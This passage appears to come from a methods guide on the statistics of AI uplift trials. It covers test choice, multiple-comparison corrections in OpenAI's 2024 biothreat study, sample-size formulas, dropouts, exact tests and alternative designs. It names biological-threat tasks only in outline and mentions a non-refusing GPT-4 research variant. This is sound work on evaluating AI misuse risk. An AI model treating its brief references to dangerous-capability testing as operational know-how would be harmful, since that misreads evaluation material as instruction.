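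Harm of this kind occurred in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. The Amazon trial compared plans people wrote from scratch with and without the model, and it also compared people's original plans with versions they had revised using the model. In at least one weapon domain, these two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. A one-sided test for improvement would have detected only the improvement.

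A one-sided test is reasonable if the decision would be the same whether AI made people perform worse or had no effect. A developer checking whether a model helps attackers may well release it in either case. Researchers who want to know how AI affects people's performance need a two-sided test, and so does anyone deciding whether to give AI to doctors. The test should be chosen in advance. A team that switches from a two-sided to a one-sided test after seeing an improvement doubles its chance of a false alarm, because a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has the same threshold for improvements as a two-sided test at the 0.10 level.

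### Fifty comparisons in OpenAI's 2024 study

So far each trial has had one test, but most studies measure several things. With 50 independent tests at a level of 0.05 and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result then needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it also lowers the power of every test.

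The best-known dispute about this correction in uplift research concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The statistical question still applies, although the model tested, GPT-4, is long out of date. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The study randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

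Each participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which ones involved the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and average completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students.

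OpenAI then ran 50 one-sided t-tests (a standard test for comparing averages), covering every measure, task and group. None was significant after the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring verdict. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He argued that OpenAI had hidden an effect it should have reported by correcting for dozens of comparisons. He thought the mistake was probably inadvertent, and he called for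 a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test and no correction.

The correction greatly reduced the study's power. If OpenAI divided the 0.05 threshold by all 50 tests, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations on one task, a difference researchers usually consider large, fell from about 87% to about 34%. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as accuracy and completeness presumably were. Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. It would not have changed the conclusion here, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's.

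Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and he compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the results are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all the tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, it would tend to lead on every task. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. The correction is meant to discourage picking the most striking of several tasks in this way, and a one-sided Fisher's test of those numbers gives a p-value of 0.17.

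OpenAI's report had already acknowledged part of this criticism. It warned that statistical methods mostly guard against false positives, whereas for evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly", but it still used a method that mostly guards against false positives. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. He also noted a scoring problem, which was that people who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and so could score about the same as people who had found nothing useful.

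Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that corrections should be lenient and that researchers should report both raw and corrected p-values. Reporting both would have helped readers of the OpenAI study, but it leaves open which p-value should determine whether a result is significant. If either is acceptable, a developer may prefer the corrected one and a critic the raw one.

Under Amazon's more recent rule, a gain on any measure counted as material uplift only if it was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the measure's range. It had to meet both conditions in two comparisons, one for plans written from scratch and one for revised plans. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, a real effect on both would pass only 64% of the time. That is a demanding standard when a false alarm leads only to more safety training and a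 retest. Amazon softened it in practice by also adding safeguards where results came close to the threshold.

### What a single primary outcome would have settled

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by naming one primary outcome before collecting data. If it had chosen total accuracy, that test would have needed no correction, and by OpenAI's own account the result would have been significant. The other measures could have been secondary outcomes, which help explain the main result but can't overturn it. Because the study had separate groups of experts and students, OpenAI would also have had to choose one group for the main test, combine the two, or split the 5% false-positive rate between them.

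Total accuracy was an obvious choice of primary outcome, as Marcus says, but OpenAI also counted how many tasks each person completed with a score of at least 8, which is arguably closer to the danger that matters. The experts with GPT-4 did better on that measure, but not significantly. Both were sensible primary outcomes, but they would have led to opposite verdicts, so anyone choosing between them after seeing the results would also have been choosing the verdict.

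Naming the outcome before the study would not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 points was dangerous. OpenAI also needed to determine beforehand how large an increase would be dangerous, and it admitted that it did not know.

The Active Site team named a primary outcome and treated success on four individual tasks as secondary. It did not correct the secondary tests, reasoning that each task involved a distinct laboratory skill and that a correction would be too conservative. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 63% of the control arm succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. Readers can disagree about how much weight to give that finding, but the trial's main result does not depend on it.

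## Calculating the number of participants

The outcome, the smallest uplift of concern and the two error rates are nearly enough to determine how many participants a simple trial needs. If the outcome is pass-or-fail, the team also has to guess the base rate, and a bad guess can harm the trial more than any of the other choices.

### Comparing two success rates

Let n be the number of people in each arm, p₀ the true success rate in the control arm, p₁ the true success rate in the AI arm, and p̄ the average of p₀ and p₁. If a team repeated the trial many times, the observed difference between the arms would vary around the true difference, p₁ − p₀. The standard error measures how much it would vary. If the AI system has no effect, both arms have the same success rate, p̄, and the standard error is √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). If it has an effect, the standard error is √((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n),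 which is usually slightly smaller.

The trial reaches significance when the observed difference is more than zα standard errors above zero. The value of zα depends on the significance level. At a one-sided level of 0.05 it is 1.645, because chance alone produces a larger difference 5% of the time. To get 90% power, the true difference has to lie another 1.282 standard errors above that bar, so that 90% of trials clear it. This second number is zβ. The true difference must therefore equal the two distances added together:

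p₁ − p₀ = zα√(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + zβ√((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people per arm:

n = [zα√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a two-sided version of this formula for surgeons planning clinical trials. (Some calculators use the second standard error in both places and come out a few people lower.) The z-values come from the normal distribution:

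| Choice | z |
|---|---|
| One-sided level of 0.05 | 1.645 |
| Two-sided level of 0.05 | 1.960 |
| Two-sided level of 0.005 | 2.807 |
| 80% power | 0.842 |
| 90% power | 1.282 |
| 95% power | 1.645 |

With a two-sided significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, detecting the doubling from 15% to 30% in the earlier example requires 121 people per arm. Detecting half that gain, a rise from 15% to 22.5%, requires 424 per arm, or 3.5 times as many. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference would quadruple the number if nothing else changed. The increase is smaller here because the lower success rate in the AI arm also slightly reduces the variance.

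### Comparing two averages

For a graded score, the variance no longer follows from the success rate, so the team has to supply it. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the true average scores in the control and AI arms, and σ₀ and σ₁ the standard deviations of individual scores:

n = (zα + zβ)²(σ₀² + σ₁²) / (μ₁ − μ₀)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points in both arms, detecting a 10-point gain with 80% power at a two-sided significance level of 0.05 requires 99 participants per arm. Detecting a 5-point gain requires 393 per arm, since halving the gain quadruples the required sample size, apart from rounding.

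The formula slightly understates the number of participants needed, because the team must estimate the standard deviations from its own data. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends the more exact t-distribution when an arm has fewer than 30 people. The correction is small. In a blood pressure example by Hickey and colleagues, the formula gives 33 people per arm and exact software gives 34.

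When σ is the same in both arms, the sample size needed for a given significance level and power depends only on the standardized difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning by default for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at a significance level of 0.005, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power. Few uplift studies have been that large. The planning trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had groups of 8 to 10. A trial with two groups of nine can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, which is a gain of at least 35 points if the standard deviation is 25 points.

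### Reworking the Active Site plan

Hong and colleagues published enough of their planning for the Active Site trial that anyone can repeat it. They began with an assumed success rate for each of the three core tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% |

They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus, and treated DNA assembly as independent of both. For two pass-or-fail outcomes with success rates p and q and correlation r, the probability of succeeding at both is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

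Without AI, the probability of succeeding at both correlated tasks is 0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.246, or 0.321. Multiplying by 0.585 for DNA assembly gives 18.8%, which matches the paper. With AI, the probability for the correlated tasks is 0.58 × 0.63 + 0.40 × 0.238, or 0.461, and multiplying by 0.855 gives 39.4%, but the paper reports 40.4%. Rounding in the published inputs is too small to explain the one-point difference. It could come from random error, since the team got its rates from simulations, or from a copying mistake.

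With the paper's own rates, a one-sided level of 0.05 and 90% power, the formula gives

n = (1.645 × 0.646 + 1.282 × 0.627)² / 0.216²

which rounds up to 75 per arm, in agreement with the paper. With 39.4% it gives 82. One percentage point in one assumed rate is worth seven people per arm, or 14 in the whole trial.

The correlation is more puzzling. Under the trial's rules, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so the success rate for the virus task could not exceed the rate for growing cells. Yet the planning rates for the AI arm are 63% for producing the virus and 58% for growing cells. The virus rates make more sense as success rates among participants who had already grown cells. In that case, the joint rates are the products of the task rates, 13.0% and 31.2%, and the trial needed 88 people per arm.

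None of these corrections is dramatic. They matter because each one raises the requirement, and the plan had little room to spare.

### How far the answer moves

The table changes one part of the Active Site plan at a time. The test is one-sided at the 0.05 level with 90% power unless otherwise noted.

| Scenario | Control rate | AI rate | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
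| Recomputed AI rate | 18.8% | 39.4% | 82 |
| Half the planned difference | 18.8% | 29.6% | 268 |
| Median forecasts | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Doubling of a 6.6% base rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 349 |
| Two-sided test at 0.05 | 18.8% | 40.4% | 92 |
| 95% power | 18.8% | 40.4% | 94 |
| Two-sided test at 0.005 | 18.8% | 40.4% | 147 |

Even the 0.005 significance level, the strictest in the table, less than doubles the size of the trial. Planning to detect a doubling of the 6.6% base rate observed in the control arm makes the trial more than four times as large. If the team also adopted the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, with a two-sided test at 0.05, it would need 530 people per arm.

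Low base rates require more participants because most of the information in a trial comes from successes. To detect a doubling of the success rate under the Active Site error rates, a team should expect about 23 successes in the control arm and 46 in the AI arm at a base rate of 6.6%, and about 25 and 51 at a base rate of 1%. These numbers are similar, but at 1% the team has to recruit more than 2,500 people per arm to reach them.

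If the forecasts had come in time, they would have been a milder warning. With 75 people per arm, the power to detect a rise from 12% to 27% is about 75%, not 90%. A team that includes a table like this one in its plan can see before recruiting which assumption it most needs to check.

### Participants who leave

To allow for dropouts, researchers usually divide n by the share of people they expect to stay. If they need 75 people per arm and expect 10% to leave, they recruit 84 per arm. Hickey and colleagues give this rule for data that go missing completely at random, when dropout only reduces the number of people in the analysis.

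The main analysis of the Active Site trial counted dropouts as failures, which lowers both success rates and shrinks the difference between them. If 20% of each arm leaves a trial of an easier task, and they would have succeeded as often as the people who stay, true rates of 60% and 80% become 48% and 64%, and the difference falls from 20 points to 16. With the Active Site trial's error rates, this trial would need 89 people per arm if nobody left. The usual allowance for dropouts, which divides by the 80% who stay, raises that to 112, but the trial would need 163 per arm when dropouts count as failures.

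The problem is milder when success is rare, because the variance shrinks along with the difference. Hong and colleagues aimed to enroll 160 people instead of 150, which allows for about 6% dropping out, but 16% left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, the usual allowance for dropout gives 90 people per arm, and counting dropouts as failures gives 96. This assumes that the planning rates described people who stayed to the end, which the paper doesn't specify. The loss would also be smaller if most of those who left would have failed anyway.

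Participants who break the study's rules can also shrink the measured difference between arms. In the earlier hypothetical example, a third of the control arm secretly used a chatbot, which reduced the apparent uplift from 15 percentage points to 10. Restoring 80% power at a two-sided significance level of 0.05 would take 294 people per arm instead of 121, but the estimate would still be 10 points.

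In large medical trials, too, some participants do not follow their assignment. In a heart surgery trial that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4% of the patients in one arm and 3.9% in the other did not receive their assigned operation. If all of these patients had the other arm's operation instead, the expected difference between the arms would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need over 50% more patients. Researchers planning uplift studies have to allow for both control participants who use AI and participants in the AI arm who don't.

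### Exact tests and rare successes

The formula for two success rates relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when only a few people succeed. Researchers then usually turn to Fisher's exact test, which reduces power, as it did in the 40-person trial. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this loss mainly to discreteness. The number of people who succeed is always a whole number, so the p-value changes in jumps.

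Suppose nine people succeed in a trial with 75 in each arm. If seven of the nine are in the AI arm, the one-sided p-value is 0.083. If eight are, it is 0.017. No p-value between these is possible, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if at least eight are in the AI arm. The test's actual false positive rate is therefore 1.7%, and it has less power than it would if it used the full 5%.

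For Fisher's test, each arm needs more people than the formula gives, by approximately 2 divided by the expected difference. For the published Active Site plan, that is 2 / 0.216, or about 9 more people per arm, for a total of 84 per arm. For a doubling from 6.6%, it is 30 more per arm, for a total of 379. The proportional increase is greatest when a trial expects few successes. Hong and colleagues registered a z-test, which matches the formula, and sized their trial for it. They switched to Fisher's test before unblinding because successes were so few. The switch was sound, but the trial was smaller than the new test required.

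Unconditional exact tests, such as Boschloo's, are an alternative to Fisher's test. Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed, whereas unconditional tests allow it to vary, which gives them a larger set of possible results. Both kinds keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compared them over a grid of 9,801 pairs of success rates and found that the unconditional tests did better. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) searches for the tests with the highest possible power, either on average or in the worst case. These tests deserve more use in trials where 20 extra novices would cost more than a week of a statistician's time.

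### Comparing subgroups

Teams often want to know whether AI helps some people more than others, for example experienced chatbot users more than beginners. To measure the uplift in each group with the same power as the original plan, a study needs as many participants in each group as the original plan had in total. Testing whether the uplift differs between the groups takes even more participants.

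Suppose a trial has N people, half of them experienced and half beginners, with each half split evenly between the arms. The average uplift is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The difference between the two groups' uplifts combines four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because this standard error is twice as large, the trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference in uplift that is the same size as the average uplift.

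The difference is often smaller than that. The title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, refers to the case in which the difference is half the average effect. The table applies the post's examples to an AI system that raises success by 20 points on average.

| Uplift for experienced users | Uplift for beginners | Difference | Participants needed, compared with the average uplift |
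|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0 points | 40 points | The same number |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 25 points | 15 points | 10 points | 16 times |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for about four times the sample, which is enough for the first two rows but not for the third. Another blog, Data Colada, also arrives at a factor of four, but for an effect that disappears in one group. This seems to contradict the first row because the two blogs start from different baselines. Data Colada compares an earlier study of one group with a new study that adds a second group, in which the effect vanishes. The new study needs twice as many people in each cell and has four cells instead of two. If the effect is 70% smaller in the second group instead of absent, the new study needs 800 people when the earlier one had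 100.

Uneven groups further increase the number of participants needed. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) shows that the variance of the comparison between groups is 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N), where p is the share of participants in one group. If only 10% of participants are experienced users, the trial needs 2.8 times as many people as it would with an even split. Recruiting a fixed quota from each group prevents an unexpectedly uneven split, but the average uplift then applies to an artificial mix of users.

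The Active Site trial had 153 participants, so four times as many would be about 600 and 16 times as many would be about 2,400. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect on cell growth depended on reasoning ability or on previous experience with biology or language models, and found no significant differences. A trial of this size could have detected only very large differences.

A study with 80% power to detect the average uplift has only 10% power to detect a difference between groups that is half as large. Differences that reach significance will be, on average, more than three times too large. Gelman and colleagues give an example in which a misleading pilot leaves a team needing 16 times its calculated sample to detect the main effect. They add that the team would need roughly 250 times the calculated sample to detect a subgroup difference half as large.

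### Simulating the trial

The formulas above assume that each person contributes one independent result, so they do not fit trials in which people work in teams or attempt several tasks, or in which one task unlocks another. Simulation can handle all of these. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the method as generating random data many times, fitting the model each time, and counting how many of the simulated studies give a significant result.

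For the Active Site trial, a team would go through these steps:

1. Write down the assumed success rate for each task in each arm, how the tasks depend on each other, and how many people will leave.
2. Use random numbers to decide what happens to each imaginary participant.
3. Run the planned test on the imaginary results, with the planned treatment of dropouts.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.
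5. Change n until the power reaches the target.
6. Set the AI arm's rates equal to the control arm's and run the program again. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate, and should not exceed the chosen level.

In pseudocode, steps 2 to 4 look like this:

```
significant = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each arm:
        successes[arm] = 0
        repeat n times:
            cells = chance(cells_rate[arm])
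            if cells: virus = chance(virus_rate_if_cells[arm])
            else:     virus = chance(virus_rate_if_no_cells[arm])
            dna  = chance(dna_rate[arm])
            stay = chance(0.90)
            if cells and virus and dna and stay:
                add 1 to successes[arm]
    if fisher_p_value(successes, n) <= 0.05:
        add 1 to significant
power = significant / 10,000
```

Here chance(x) is true with probability x. Without AI, the virus rates are 61% for people who grew cells and 21% for people who did not. With AI, they are 79% and 40%. These rates are set to reproduce the correlation of 0.40. To impose the trial's actual rule, the team would set the virus rate for people who did not grow cells to zero in both arms.

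With 75 people per arm, 10% dropouts and Fisher's test, the power is a little under 80% by the approximations given earlier. Restoring it to 90% would take about 105 people per arm. The recomputed rate, the dropouts and the change of test each look minor, but together they would increase the number of participants by 40%.

The number of repetitions limits the precision of the estimated power. When power is 90%, 1,000 repetitions estimate it to within about 2 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 0.6. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the program's assumptions, so an optimistic base rate distorts the result as much as it would in a formula.

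A simulation is also easy to misreport. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) pre-registered one for an experiment on political messages, which came from either a human or an AI system and aimed either to inform or to persuade. With 1,000 repetitions and 450 people in each of the four cells, power was 100% for each main effect and 90% for the interaction, which is the difference in the AI effect between persuasive and informational messages. The reported standard deviation is 1.2, but the effect sizes reported with it match a standard deviation of 1.3. A value of 1.2 would have given about 94% power, so the mismatch did no harm. Readers can spot it only because the paper's simulation inputs were published.

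Mistakes in these calculations seem to be common. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) reports a randomized trial of PowerGPT, an AI system that chooses a statistical test and calculates the sample size. Participants with the system got 94.1% of their sample size estimates right, compared with 55.4% for those without it. A second person should therefore recalculate the sample size before recruitment starts, preferably by a different method.

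### What a pilot can tell

A pilot is good for finding practical problems, such as instructions that people misread, equipment that fails, tasks that take twice as long as planned and graders who disagree. The Los Alamos pilot identified the day on which most people failed. Paskov and colleagues report one practitioner's suggestion to use AI agents as extra pilot participants, which could expose badly designed tasks at little cost. But agents may behave quite differently from people, so their success rate can't replace a human base rate.

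A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of that base rate. If two of ten people succeed, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%. Under the Active Site error rates, detecting a doubling requires 89 people per arm if the true rate is 20% and 388 if it is 6%. A rate of 51% cannot double. A pilot with no successes in ten is compatible with a base rate as high as 28%.

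Estimates of the success rate improve only slowly as a pilot gets larger. If 10 of 50 people succeed, the confidence interval runs from 11% to 33%, and the number of participants needed to detect a doubling still ranges from 194 per arm at the low end of that interval to 38 at the high end. Since a pilot can't usefully estimate the uplift, it makes sense to put nearly everyone in the control condition and give the AI system to just enough people to check that it works.

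Active Site consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but the core tasks were still much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots or giving participants more time to finish. Hickey and colleagues advise teams that are unsure to calculate the sample size for several plausible scenarios and use the largest. That is sensible if the scenarios give sample sizes of 75 and 118, but less so if they give 89 and 388, in which case a team may do better to make the task easier or choose an outcome that more people achieve.

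### When the number is out of reach

Budgets often determine the number of participants. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed used law students in a study of legal work because practicing lawyers cost too much. A team with a limited budget can start from the largest trial it can afford and calculate the smallest effect that trial would have enough power to detect.

The median uplift study in those interviews had 110 participants. With 55 per arm, a two-sided significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, a trial can detect a rise from 15% to about 38%, or from 5% to about 23%. It would fail to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% about five times out of six. The team can then decide whether such a trial is worth running or to work with another laboratory.

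*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, provisionally recommends that reports make clear what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept it small. The best way to do this is to give a pair of success rates. "This trial could reliably detect a rise from 5% to 23%" is far more informative than "the sample was small".

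## Designs that need fewer participants

A team that can't recruit as many participants as the formula requires can often switch to a design that needs fewer. Much of the variation in an uplift study comes from differences between people, because some novices would do well without AI and others would do badly with it. The designs in the table either remove part of that variation from the comparison or average it out. The first row repeats the earlier example, in which a graded score has a standard deviation of 25 points and a plain trial needs 99 people per arm for 80% power to detect a 10-point gain.

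| Design | Assumption | Multiply the number by | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, one task each | None | 1 | 198 |
| Two arms, matched in pairs | Partners' scores correlate at r = 0.3 | 1 − r | 138 |
| Two arms, adjusted for a baseline test | Baseline and final scores correlate at r = 0.7 | 1 − r² | 102 |
| Two arms, m = 5 tasks each | A person's scores on two tasks correlate at ρ = 0.3 | (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m | 88 |
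| Everyone does one task with AI and one without | The same, at ρ = 0.3 | (1 − ρ) / 2 | 69 |

The reduction in sample size depends on correlations that the team usually has to guess, and some of these designs create biases that a plain two-arm trial avoids.

### Twenty answers from each of ten people

Giving each participant several tasks is an easy way to get more information, but it adds much less than the same number of answers from separate people would. Suppose five people work with AI and five without, and each answers 20 questions. The AI arm gets 30 of its 100 answers right, and the control arm gets 15. The p-value would be about 0.01 if the 200 answers were independent, but they aren't, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right too.

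The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If each person gives m answers, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per person and a modest ρ of 0.10, the design effect is 2.9, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. The corrected p-value is about 0.17. When there is no effect, a team that ignored this correlation would declare one about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

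Adding questions per person brings rapidly diminishing returns. If ρ is 0.10, answers from ten people are equivalent to at most 100 independent answers, however many questions each person answers, while 20 people answering ten questions each provide the equivalent of 105. If ρ is 0.3, 200 answers from ten people are equivalent to only 30. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish their intraclass correlations, which would reduce guesswork for later teams.

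The same correction applies when researchers assign whole groups. *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (2026), a plan for a study of students who program with AI, assigns class sections instead of individuals and assumes a ρ of 0.10. A section of 20 students then counts as about seven independent students. If an arm has only one section, no correction can separate the effect of the AI condition from that of the section's teacher.

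### Working with and without AI

In a crossover design, each person does some tasks with AI and some without, and half start with AI. Each person's general ability affects both scores, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The more consistent people are from task to task, the fewer participants the trial needs. If the correlation between people's scores with and without AI were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the trial in the table would need 50 people instead of 69.

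Testing each participant both with and without AI does not remove differences in how much AI helps each person. If uplift averages 15 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15 points between people, the estimated average from ten participants has a standard error of at least 4.7 points, even if they answer thousands of questions.

A more serious risk is carryover, which happens when the first condition affects performance in the second. Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points, and people who start with AI learn enough from it to keep 4 of those points when they lose access. Half of the scores without AI are then 4 points too high, and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 8. Crossovers therefore suit short, unrelated tasks. They would not have worked in the Active Site trial, because novices who learned to grow cells with a chatbot's help would still know how after losing access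 to it.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned crossover study on fixing security flaws in software. After two practice tasks, each of 60 freelance developers will repair four flawed programs, two with a chatbot and two without. One group will use the chatbot on the programs that the other group repairs without it, so every program will be repaired both ways. The researchers will use hidden security tests to find out whether AI leads to more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the code open to attack.

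In a pilot with eight PhD students, the average repair took 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without. Two of the 16 repairs without AI were fake fixes, and none of the 16 with AI were. The pilot's more useful finding was that 20 minutes per program was often too short, so the researchers extended the limit to 30.

The planned analysis makes only partial use of the crossover design. The model for repair times includes a term for each person, but the test for fake fixes, a Fisher's exact test, pools all the repairs as if 240 different people had made them. The pooled test will usually lose power because it counts differences in skill between people as noise, although the crossover has already removed them. It can also give too many false positives if AI helps some developers and badly misleads others. Comparing each person's fake fixes with and without AI would avoid both problems.

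### Matched pairs, strata and baseline skill

When carryover rules out a crossover, researchers can pair similar people and randomly give AI to one member of each pair. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Automation*, a study of penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience in penetration testing. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

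Participants with AI produced more valid findings, reached more machines, and more often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. The highest individual score, however, came from someone without AI. The same AI system working alone never got into an internal machine, so testing only the model would have understated what people could do with it.

With 40 people in two unmatched arms, a trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.91 standard deviations. Matching participants in pairs lowers this to about 0.78 if partners' scores correlate at 0.3. This is a useful improvement, but the study can still detect only large effects. Matching on a trait that barely predicts the outcome gains almost nothing, and one dropout usually removes both members of the pair from a paired analysis.

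Stratified assignment is a looser version of matching. The team sorts people into a few groups, or strata, and randomizes within each. Suppose 12 of 40 participants are skilled programmers. If the team randomly splits all 40 into two arms of 20, one arm will get at least eight of the 12 about 30% of the time. If skilled people succeed half the time and the others 10% of the time, an 8–4 split alone creates a gap of 8 percentage points between the arms' expected success rates. Stratifying by skill prevents this by putting six skilled programmers in each arm.

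*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying participants by skill in the subject and familiarity with AI whenever a trial has fewer than 500 people. Large trials benefit less because chance imbalances shrink as the arms grow. Small trials can use only a few strata, since four yes-or-no traits already create 16 groups, many of them nearly empty.

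Researchers can also adjust for baseline skill in the analysis. They test everyone before assignment, then compare people in the two arms who had the same baseline score. A baseline test that correlates with the outcome at 0.7 roughly halves the number of participants needed, but one that correlates at 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. Researchers have to take the baseline measure before participants learn their assignment, because adjusting for something that AI use can change, such as confidence after a week with AI, removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They also have to choose the adjustment in advance, since trying several and keeping the best one inflates false positives.

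### What a pass mark throws away

Yu and colleagues gave each finding between 1 and 8 points for severity and added the points up. A graded score like this can save as many participants as any change to the assignment. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and AI raises everyone's performance by the same small amount. A team that records only whether each person passes a mark needs more people than one that records the full score:

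| Share of people who pass | People needed, compared with the full score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 4.5 times |

The penalty is largest for hard tasks, which matter most in studies of catastrophic misuse. But the table assumes that AI helps equally at every level of performance, so it does not apply if AI helps only with the early steps.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

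The computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, combined two designs. Ten people without a STEM background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet search alone. Forty-seven people with STEM backgrounds did longer coding tasks, typically one each, in a single condition.

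The reported 4.16-fold gain in accuracy is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.5-fold gain.

Ten people made nearly 90% of the attempts behind this result. The paper lists 206 questions for the first group, most of them attempted by two participants, which makes 394 attempts, or about 39 per person. The coding tasks add about 60 attempts. The precision of the overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how the analysis treats these ten people.

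Zhang and colleagues describe in detail their mixed-effects model for measures of how participants wrote and behaved. The model estimates an average effect while allowing people and questions to vary around it. Each person and each question has a separate baseline, called a random intercept, because some people do better in both conditions and some questions are harder. The model can also include a separate AI effect for each person, called a random slope.

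The slope, which lets the benefit of AI vary from person to person, matters most for the width of the interval. When the full model failed to fit the data, the researchers tried again without the slope. That model treats AI as equally helpful to everyone, so its interval reflects how these ten people might do on more questions, but not the possibility that ten other novices would benefit more or less. If the accuracy estimate of 4.16 comes from a model without slopes, its interval is probably too narrow for a claim about novices in general.

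For the measures of writing and behavior, the researchers report keeping only questions with responses from at least five people. This is puzzling because most questions had two participants, so hardly any of the written ones should have met that threshold.

The main conclusion is still fairly safe. If the true standard error were twice the reported one, the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 1.6 to 10.9, which still excludes 1 (no effect). The design also has biases that the statistical model can't correct. The ten participants alternated conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Any biology they learned from the AI models could have helped them later when they worked without AI, which would make the estimate too low. They also knew when they had AI, which could have made the estimate too high.

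### METR's study of software developers

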